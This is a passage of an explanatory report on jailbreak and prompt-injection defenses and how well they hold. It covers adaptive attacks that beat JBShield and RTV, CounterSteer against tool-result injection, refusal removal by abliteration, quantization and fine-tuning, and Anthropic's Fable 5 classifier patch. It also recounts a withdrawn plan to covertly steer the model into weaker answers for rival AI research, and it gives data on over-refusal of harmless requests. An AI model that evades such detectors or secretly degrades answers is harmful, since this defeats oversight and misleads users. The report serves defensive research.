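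The automated search and the human contest had 29 test scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Among people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. A developer who relies only on automated attacks would therefore miss holes that people can find.

These budgets are small for a determined attacker but not trivial for someone using a monitored service. Some defenses made attacks harder. MELON, which runs a model twice to check whether hidden text is controlling it, reduced successful contest submissions against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%. An attacker would therefore need about 250 submissions on average, compared with 9 without the defense. But the defenses' effects were inconsistent. On another version of Gemini, a filter called PromptGuard coincided with a rise in successful submissions from 9.3% to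 23.8%.

Defenses that make adaptive attacks harder can also make the model much less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard lowered the automated search's success rate from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. But it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

A more recent study, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), avoids both weaknesses in its evaluation. It trains a separate attacker for each model it tests and gives that attacker eight attempts per example. It also measures whether the model still completes the user's task.

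### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield is closer to the steering methods in this report. It computes two scores from a prompt's activations. The toxic score measures how far the prompt resembles harmful requests, and the jailbreak score measures how far it resembles known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both are high enough:

s(toxic) ≥ T(toxic) and s(jailbreak) ≥ T(jailbreak)

JBShield's second component steers the model by strengthening the toxic signal and weakening the jailbreak signal. The JBShield paper reports a 0% attack success rate for an adaptive form of GCG on Llama-3-8B.

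In May 2026, Derya and Sunar designed a different adaptive attack. Because the detector requires two high scores, an attacker needs to lower only one of them. If both thresholds are 0.5, a prompt with scores of 0.4 and 0.9 passes, however clearly it looks like a jailbreak. Their attack lowered the toxic score and weakened the model's refusal at the same time, using at most 600 search steps per request.

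The attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against the detector and up to 30.7% when JBShield's steering component was also active. These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no attack text. In the test with the 53.4% rate, the search produced text for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the original 100. When the researchers recalibrated the detector with different numbers of examples, the attack still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time. JBShield's earlier result of 0% shows that an adaptive test can miss attacks its designers didn't think of.

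Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It records the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares this list, f, with the averages for harmless prompts and for plain harmful prompts, using Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

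Here μ is the average for one group, and Σ describes how much each of the 15 numbers varies within the group and how they vary together. A difference counts for more in a number that varies little within the group. For example, if two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1, a shift of 0.05 contributes 5 standard deviations in the first and 0.5 in the second.

RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups, because a jailbreak may create such an unusual pattern when it interferes with refusal. It doesn't need to flag plain harmful requests, which the model normally refuses.

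RTV detected all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of legitimate prompts. Derya and Sunar then gave an attacker complete knowledge of RTV, including its threshold. The better of two new attacks succeeded 7% of the time and took an average of 514.5 search steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. The attacker has to disturb the refusal signal to break the model's refusal, but doing so tends to create the pattern that RTV detects.

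Most searches behind the 7% figure used up the limit of 600 steps, so a higher limit might let more of them succeed. However, the successful searches took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that some requests are easy to disguise and the rest are much harder. The evidence is also limited because the researchers who built RTV designed the attacks on it themselves and tested only one model.

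RTV also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without adapting to it. It detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, which read like ordinary language, while JBShield detected 77%. A 5% false alarm rate would also be too high for many services, and lowering it to 1% reduced RTV's detection of the attack on JBShield from 100% to 81%.

### CounterSteer, a steering defense that mostly held

CounterSteer is the best evidence here that steering can withstand an informed attacker, although it addresses prompt injection and not jailbreaks. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, published in September, computes a direction d from the difference between cases in which a model followed a hidden instruction and cases in which it resisted one. Software then steers the model away from that direction while it reads anything returned by a tool:

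h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

The number α sets the steering strength, and σ scales it to the normal variation in the model's activations. The rest of the formula restores the activation's original length. If h is (3, 4) and steering subtracts (3, 0), the result is (0, 4), which the formula stretches to (0, 5).

The defense steers every token of every tool result, so it has no detector for an attacker to fool. It can do this because the software can identify which text came from a tool. A developer can't simply apply the same method to jailbreaks, because they come from the user, whose legitimate requests the model is supposed to follow.

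Russinovich tested the defense on five open-weight models with 8 billion to 106 billion weights, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. The success rate of attacks fixed in advance fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, while the models kept 93–100% of their normal performance on legitimate tasks. A second benchmark used an attacker that rewrote each hidden instruction for six rounds against the defended model. The defense cut the attacker's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B.

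On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's starting texts succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of adaptation added only 2.8 percentage points. Even an attacker who had the exact steering vector and full access to the model succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. Replaying 2,052 attacks from an earlier public contest produced no successes, so a developer who ran only the replay would have missed the attacks that still work.

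The defense was much weaker against one kind of attack. In a tool hijack, hidden text makes the model use a tool that the attacker chose, such as sending an unwanted email. In parameter manipulation, the model makes the call that the user wanted but with a detail changed, such as the recipient's address. Russinovich tried 24 wordings for each of 18 examples of each kind on gpt-oss-20b:

| With CounterSteer | Examples broken | Success per attempt |
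|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | 3 of 18 | 0.7% |
| Parameter manipulation | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |

Without CounterSteer, parameter manipulation broke all 18 examples and succeeded on 70.8% of attempts. Bland corrections were the most effective wordings against the defense, whereas most of the steering direction had come from commanding instructions.

The timing of the model's decision seems to explain the difference. Classifiers could barely predict whether the model would adopt the altered detail when they used activations at the hidden text, but they predicted it well at the point where the model wrote that detail into its tool call. Steering at that point did not help, though. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases with steering and 5 of 65 without it. By then the model may already have copied the false detail into its own reasoning.

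In the same test, parameter manipulation succeeded in 1 of 18 cases against SecAlign, a defense that trains the model's weights. But SecAlign's training had included the styles of wording used in the test, and Nasr and colleagues broke a related model, Meta SecAlign, 96% of the time.

CounterSteer also makes a model worse at reasoning about the text it reads. When Russinovich placed test questions inside steered text, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and compliance with detailed instructions fell by 15.2 points. The adaptive tests covered mainly two models and did not include people attacking the defense live. The lack of human attackers is an important gap because people did better than automated search in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

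### What "closed" can mean

No finite set of attacks can show that a hole is closed to every attacker. Suppose a patched model resists 300 independent attempts. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1%. But this estimate applies only to attempts like those in the test, and an adaptive attacker will make different ones.

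A developer can still make a more limited claim by stating the attacker's access, knowledge and budget. For example, "An attacker who knows the defense and sees only text had no successes in 800 queries" is a much stronger claim than "The patch blocks the publicly listed jailbreaks." Other researchers can check the stronger claim by trying a better attack with the same budget.

A patch that forces attackers to make more attempts is useful even if some attack still works. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 143 attempts on average to succeed when the success rate is 0.7%, but only about three when it is 30.3%. On a monitored service, 143 attempts give the company many more chances to notice the attacker, suspend the account or repair the hole. Casual users will probably give up long before making that many.

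Slowing an attacker down helps less when the attacker can work in private. RTV made the average search 13 times longer, but this raised it only from about 40 steps to about 515, and an attacker with a copy of the model can run those steps unseen. If the search produces a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the search. A patch that slows attackers down is therefore most useful when the developer can see the attempts and change the defense before a successful attack spreads.

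## Does a patch survive when the weights are changed?

A patch often doesn't survive, even when nobody is trying to remove it. Training a patched model for a new task, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, can reopen a hole. Someone who has the weights and wants to remove the model's refusals can usually do so within minutes. Some defenses against this work well, but each has passed tests against only one or two kinds of attack.

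### Harmless fine-tuning

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models on three ordinary tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders. On average, the share of plain harmful requests that the models answered rose from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral-7B.

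Every training order made both models less safe, but by very different amounts. Llama answered 10.4% of harmful requests after training only on the science questions, and an average of 47.7% when those questions came last. A developer therefore can't check each training job once and assume it will have the same effect after other jobs.

There are several explanations for the damage. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), earlier studies found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, and that further training tends to pull a model back toward its original training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) suggests that harmful prompts may move away from the region of activations that leads to refusal, or that the region itself may shift.

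In the toy model from earlier sections, the model refuses when the first number exceeds 2.5, and a patch raises the jailbreak's first number from 1.5 to 3. Suppose fine-tuning then lowers the first number by 0.6 for all harmful prompts. The jailbreak's number drops to 2.4, so it works again, while a plain harmful request drops from 4 to 3.4 and is still refused. A developer who retested only plain requests would not notice that the jailbreak works again.

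One remedy is replay, which mixes safety examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to every 5,000 task examples. Of these, 350 were harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. The training loss was:

L = L(task) + β · L(answers) + α · L(match)

L(answers) is small when the model gives the paired answers, and L(match) is small when it gives possible next tokens about the same scores as the original model did. Setting β or α to 0 removes the corresponding term. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

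| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: XSTest refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Tasks + answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Tasks + matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Tasks + both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Training on the paired answers made both models much safer than they were at the start, but they then refused about a quarter of XSTest's harmless questions. Matching kept each model close to its original behavior, so Mistral still answered about half of all harmful requests. For a model that already has a good patch, matching is probably the better choice, provided the replayed examples include the patched jailbreak. Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so they would not have revealed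 these differences.

### Weight edits after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also erase a calculated weight edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this on edits to models' factual knowledge, comparing 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning. The table shows the share of edits that worked in Llama-2 on one set of questions. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use the same kind of key-value formula as DELMAN, but AlphaEdit also confines each edit to the null space of the model's existing knowledge.

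| Method | Number of edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

The losses depend heavily on the model. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, training all the weights reduced the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits only from 99.1% to 98.7%.

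AlphaEdit's edits worked better at first but faded more under LoRA fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of placing edits in the null space, because nothing in later training would preserve an edit along directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. A safety edit designed to avoid affecting ordinary text could have the same weakness, but the study did not test safety edits.

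Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning may not be enough to protect the edits. Wen (2025) found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that freezing them preserved edits much better. But in tests by Cheng and colleagues, training only the other layers erased more edits than training every layer. Developers have to check which result applies to their model.

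### Does a steering vector still fit?

Fine-tuning can't erase a steering vector, which is stored outside the weights, but it can change the activations the vector acts on. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during ordinary instruction training. The direction drifted in all three, fastest early in training, so a steering vector is worth retesting even after a short run.

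After Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three tasks, the new refusal direction had an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.74 in Mistral and 0.89 in Llama. In Mistral, the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations also shrank by 28%. This smaller gap would leave a gate with a fixed threshold less room for error, even if the vector still pointed in the right direction.

An old vector can still work surprisingly well after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues edited the medical Llama-2 in a way that acts like steering. When they used the original model's refusal direction in the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction worked best, GCG's success rate fell from 31% to 4%. The fine-tuned model's own direction lowered it only to 25% in that same layer. The original direction lowered it only to 20% in the layer where it had worked best before fine-tuning. So a developer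 may be able to keep the vector but should search for the layer again.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. Most kept some of their benefit when the researchers moved them between the base, chat and mathematics versions of a model.

### Compression

Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The software rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rule for a group of weights:

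Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1)

Here N is the number of bits and Δ is the distance between allowed values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning has changed another weight from 0.32 to 0.34. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1, and both versions round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, and the two versions round to about 0.319 and 0.338, which preserves the change.

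Zhang and colleagues made models unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The methods that also protected general ability left 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. Compressing the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while compressing them to 8 bits made little difference. Protecting general ability contributes to the problem because it keeps the changes to the weights small.

The effect seems weaker for dangerous knowledge. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used gradient ascent to lower Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and 4-bit compression raised it only to 31.0%. Across the older methods they tested, compression usually changed scores by a few points in either direction. The largest recovery was 13 points, on cybersecurity questions.

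This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of rounding. Sadhu and colleagues calculate that typical changes to a weight were 47 to 828 times smaller than the rounding step. If rounding had erased all of these changes, the scores should have returned to their original levels. But *QUAIL* (2026) describes the loss of a small change as likely, not certain, because some weights lie close to a rounding boundary. If each change is one fiftieth of a step, about one weight in fifty crosses a boundary and moves by a full step. The total change can therefore partly survive, with added noise.

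Sadhu and colleagues also designed a method, MANSU, to withstand compression. It limits unlearning to the feed-forward layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers, then enlarges any change there that is smaller than the rounding step. The biology score fell to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further to 39.0%, while general knowledge fell from 60.3% to 57.3%. A biology score of 39.0% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. NPO, the older method described earlier, did nearly as well on this model, with 42.3% after compression.

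*KUDA* (2026) reports that most of its unlearning survived quantization to both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports similar resistance at 4 bits after changing only about 0.1% of the weights.

These studies cover unlearning, but rounding can affect any small change to the weights, including an edit that strengthens refusal. A patch should therefore be tested on the compressed version of the model that people will use.

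### Merging and further patches

Merging combines models by averaging their weights, often to get the skills of each without more training. If only one of two otherwise identical models has a patch, averaging them equally halves the patch. In the toy model, an edit that raises the jailbreak's first number by 80%, from 1.5 to 2.7, makes the model refuse. Half of the edit raises it only to 2.1, and the jailbreak works again.

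Even averaging two patches can fail completely, as it did with Arif and colleagues' two prefixes. Merging can also restore safety. SafeMERGE does this by merging selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safer one, but it raised false refusals by 11 to 19 percentage points in Chhabra and colleagues' comparison.

Patches can interfere with each other even when no weights are averaged. Cheng and colleagues found that increasing the number of MEMIT edits to Llama-2 from 100 to 1,000 lowered the edits' success rate from 86.0% to 51.4%, before any fine-tuning. AlphaEdit's success rate fell much less, so the limit depends on the editing method. Blocking one jailbreak can require many edits if each covers a single harmful word, though a safety team would rarely need thousands.

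Applying the same repair twice can also remove its benefit. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used steering vectors during training to improve a model's performance. Adding the vector again when the trained model ran removed the gain. The vectors were not for refusal, but developers who train a steering patch into the weights and leave the steering software switched on may see the same loss.

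### Removing refusal on purpose

Someone who downloads a model can leave out any patch that depends on separate software, such as a steering vector. Removing refusal from the weights takes only a little more effort. According to *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), an automated search can do it within minutes on one graphics processor. By May 2026, the developers of one such tool had counted more than 3,000 models made with it.

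Models stay useful after their refusal is removed by editing the weights, a process commonly called "abliteration." *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that abliteration cut three small models' refusal of harmful requests from 93–100% to 14–21%, while their general knowledge scores fell by less than two points. Edits that write along the refusal direction, such as ROSI and SPECTRA, probably add little protection against abliteration, because erasing that direction also erases what they add.

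Fine-tuning can also remove a patch, sometimes without access to the weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a case in which fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples removed the safeguards of GPT-4, a closed model. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning with loosely related public text.

Developers also can't count on newer models to resist tampering better. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to strip of their refusals.

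### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues propose defending a model by changing how it refuses, since short, uniform refusals may make the refusal direction easier to erase. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses and explains why. They trained the models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary instructions.

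After the same attack, the retrained models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests. Retraining lowered their general knowledge scores by about one point. The attack also did more damage to them than to ordinary models. The retrained Llama-2 gave coherent answers 89% of the time after the attack, while the ordinary version always did. This suggests refusal had become harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

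The study tested only the removal of a single direction, not fine-tuning or the removal of several directions at once. It also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, which matters because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw a similar effect in a model that refused many such requests. Erasing the refusal direction removed 69% of refusals in the original Llama-3-8B but only 6% after replay with paired answers, the method that made the model refuse a quarter of XSTest.

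*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is randomly removed. Young reports that this cut attack success by about 95%.

### Misleading the attacker's measurements

The defense in *Bait-and-Recover* interferes with the attacker's search for the refusal direction by adding pairs of small trained matrices to neighboring layers. The first in each pair, the bait, distorts the activations the attacker measures. The second, in the next layer, undoes the distortion before it can affect the answer.

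In the toy model, harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so an attacker who subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one gets (3, 0). If the bait moves the harmful average to (1, 3), the attacker gets (0, 2) instead and erases the second number. The next layer restores the first number to 4, and the model still refuses.

Training the bait lowers a measure of how clearly the two groups differ at the point of measurement:

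F = ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖² / (V(harmful) + V(harmless))

Here μ is a group's average activation and V is its total variance. A separate objective keeps the activations after the recovery layer close to the originals.

The researchers tested four models against an automated search for edits with little effect on harmless prompts. After the best edit it found, the refusal rate averaged 16.25% in the original models and 71.75% in the defended ones. When they allowed larger side effects, the rates were 3.75% and 54%. General knowledge hardly changed, although the smallest model's score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points.

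These results cover only one search tool, with its usual way of estimating the direction. The researchers state that the defense does not protect against fine-tuning. The bait works by misleading the attacker, so the most important missing test is against an attacker who expects it.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to withstand fine-tuning. The developer simulates an attacker's training runs while training the model and rewards versions whose safeguards survive them. This is closer to what an open-weight model needs, but a defense against one kind of change may not stop another. Young describes a later test in which attackers edited the weights of Llama-3.1-8B directly and kept the best of 96 attempts. They succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against defenses designed for fine-tuning, compared with 99% against the undefended model.

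Young warns that even among fine-tuning attacks, small changes to the attack can overturn a claim that a patch is durable. Developers should therefore test a patch against different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning before relying on the result.

### Retesting and reapplying

A developer who controls the weights should repeat the tests after every change, running the saved jailbreak prompts, their variants and similar harmless prompts on the final compressed or merged model. If the hole has reopened, the developer can retune the steering layer and threshold, recalculate the edit, or add back a stored update, as with K-FADE.

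A developer who releases the weights cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded, so it should test before release whether the patch survives compression, harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to remove it. No defense described here has withstood the full range of removal attacks, so the developer should also base the decision to release the model on what it could do if it never refused.

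## How do companies close a jailbreak in a model already in use?

The quickest way to close a jailbreak in a model already in use is to change the filters around it rather than the model itself. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after the US government objected to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The new filter blocked the reported technique almost every time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic has since loosened some of its filters.

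### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes safety classifiers that check Fable 5's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

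Before the release, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. On June 12, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past the filters within two days of the launch and extracted cyberattack manuals.

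The same day, the Commerce Department issued an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

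The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Officials described the source of the jailbreak report as a "highly credible trusted partner."

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It also argued that if every company had to recall a model over such a finding, nearly all releases of leading models would stop.

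CNAS partly supports both positions. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, so the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers is always approximate, and attackers can always find gaps in it. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak within six hours. But a developer can make the gaps much harder to find. In January, testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours to break one of Anthropic's defenses and found no universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. By this reasoning, developers can't meet a demand for a model with no jailbreaks, but it may be reasonable to demand that they fix a particular one.

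Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behavior in the Amazon report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. According to Anthropic, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the company doesn't say by how much.

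The 99% figure measures only whether the patch stops the reported attack. Anthropic's announcement gives no success rate for reworded versions of that attack or for an attacker who knows about the new classifier.

### How serious was the bypass?

The dispute arose partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The table applies the criteria to the Amazon report. The last three entries are judgments based on the public descriptions.

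| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several vulnerabilities, but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Little effort to find flaws; exploit code for only one of them |
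| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Probably easy, since it resembled an ordinary request to fix code |

Under the draft rules, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, however easy or widely known it is. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would therefore be rated level 0.

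This rating depends entirely on the comparison, which covers only the flaws described in the report. If the same technique could make Fable 5 find much harder flaws in other software, the capability gain would be larger. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set the underlying model apart, but the company ran the comparison and wrote the first draft of the rating scale.

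CNAS proposes that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from several companies. These tests would settle the question better than either side's account. CNAS's own four criteria for severity are whether a jailbreak works on many requests, whether it works in long tasks as well as single answers, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. CNAS also rates content that is already available elsewhere as less severe, so the two schemes would probably lead to the same conclusion about the Amazon report if Anthropic's facts are right.

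A jailbreak's rating can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage filter. A probe, which is a very small classifier, screens all traffic by reading the model's own activations. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation.

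The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a trained weight, adds the results, and adds a constant b:

s = w · h + b

The probe flags the request if s is above zero. In the toy model from earlier sections, let w be (1, 1) and b be −3.5. The jailbreak at (1.5, 3) scores 1.0 and a typical harmful prompt at (4, 1) scores 1.5, so the probe flags both. The harmless chemistry question at (1.8, 1) scores −0.7 and passes.

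A reworded jailbreak at (1.5, 1.9) scores −0.1 and also passes. The developer can catch it by raising b to −2.7, which increases every score by 0.8, but the chemistry question then scores 0.1 and is flagged too. Anthropic calls deliberately flagging more than necessary a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Most jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter, so if the margin is wide, the requests they unlock are probably harmless anyway.

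Using two stages saves computation. If a service gets a million requests a day and the probe flags 5% of them, the larger classifier processes only 50,000. The probe can raise many false alarms because the classifier can correct them, but it must miss very few harmful requests, since the classifier checks only what the probe flags. If the probe catches 99% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 95% of those, the whole filter catches about 94%.

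To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks written by automated attackers. Much of the data consisted of long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these would make large-scale abuse possible.

In one test, the model tried to write exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work before it was flagged. Nobody tried to hide the purpose of these tasks, so the result measures the safeguards' coverage, not their resistance to jailbreaks.

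Changing such a filter is quicker than changing the model. The classifier is smaller, so training it takes less computing power. The main model's weights stay the same, so every answer that passes the filter is as good as before, and the developer doesn't have to repeat tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. If the new classifier causes trouble, the developer can put the old one back.

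A false alarm from Fable 5's filter may also do less harm than one from the internal patches described earlier, because the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. This is still a real loss for some professionals. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, found at launch that the filter rerouted routine defensive tasks such as responding to a break-in, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

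### Loosening the filters

After closing a hole with a broad filter, a company has to find out how much of the filter it can remove. Anthropic began with biology, where it had deliberately blocked almost every request at launch. On August 7, it announced a new classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised its classifier, which learns from written rules about what to block and what to allow. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules, and retrained and tested the classifier. Fable 5 can now help users interpret lab results or understand symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to a weaker model.

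Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity filter when it released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), all users can now ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The filter still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It also still blocks exploit development. Kelly, writing for a software vendor, quotes Anthropic as saying that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with the previous safeguards.

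So Anthropic now allows much of the behavior in the Amazon report, which was mainly about finding flaws in code. This fits the company's view that the original bypass was minor. But it has also deliberately reopened part of the hole closed in June, so a developer who kept the June jailbreak as a permanent test would have to update what counts as a failure.

The system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but critical is the highest level on Anthropic's scale, so the statement does not rule out less serious ones. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak when they tested the earlier Fable 5 in July.

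### Steering in a commercial model

Anthropic has also listed steering among the safeguards for a released model, though for a different purpose. The original system card for Fable 5, which software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on June 10, described a safeguard against people using the model to build competing leading models. Anthropic would make the model less effective at this work by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA adapters. It would not tell users or switch them to another model.

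The secrecy caused an outcry because a researcher doing legitimate work might get worse answers without knowing why. The company told *Wired* that it had made "the wrong tradeoff," according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Within two days of the launch, the company replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

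The episode suggests that Anthropic considered steering practical for a very large model with many users. The quoted text lists possible methods but doesn't identify which ones were running, so it is weak evidence that steering works well in such a service. The episode also points to an advantage of classifiers that has little to do with security, which is that they make clear decisions the company can count and show to the user, while steering changes an answer in ways that neither the company nor the user may notice.

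### Turning a few attacks into a filter

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested whether a few examples of a new jailbreak are enough to train a filter. It used six kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers, conversations that gradually approach a harmful request, and prompts that another language model keeps rewriting.

The method has three steps:

1. The developer collects at least one successful example of each kind.
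2. A language model writes imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers asked for 1,000 imitations per kind.
3. The developer uses the examples, the imitations and ordinary harmless prompts to build a filter that checks each prompt before the main model answers.

The researchers compared five filters protecting GPT-4o and two smaller models. The best was Llama Guard 2, an existing safety classifier, trained further on the new data. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6% for unseen variants, such as a different cipher.

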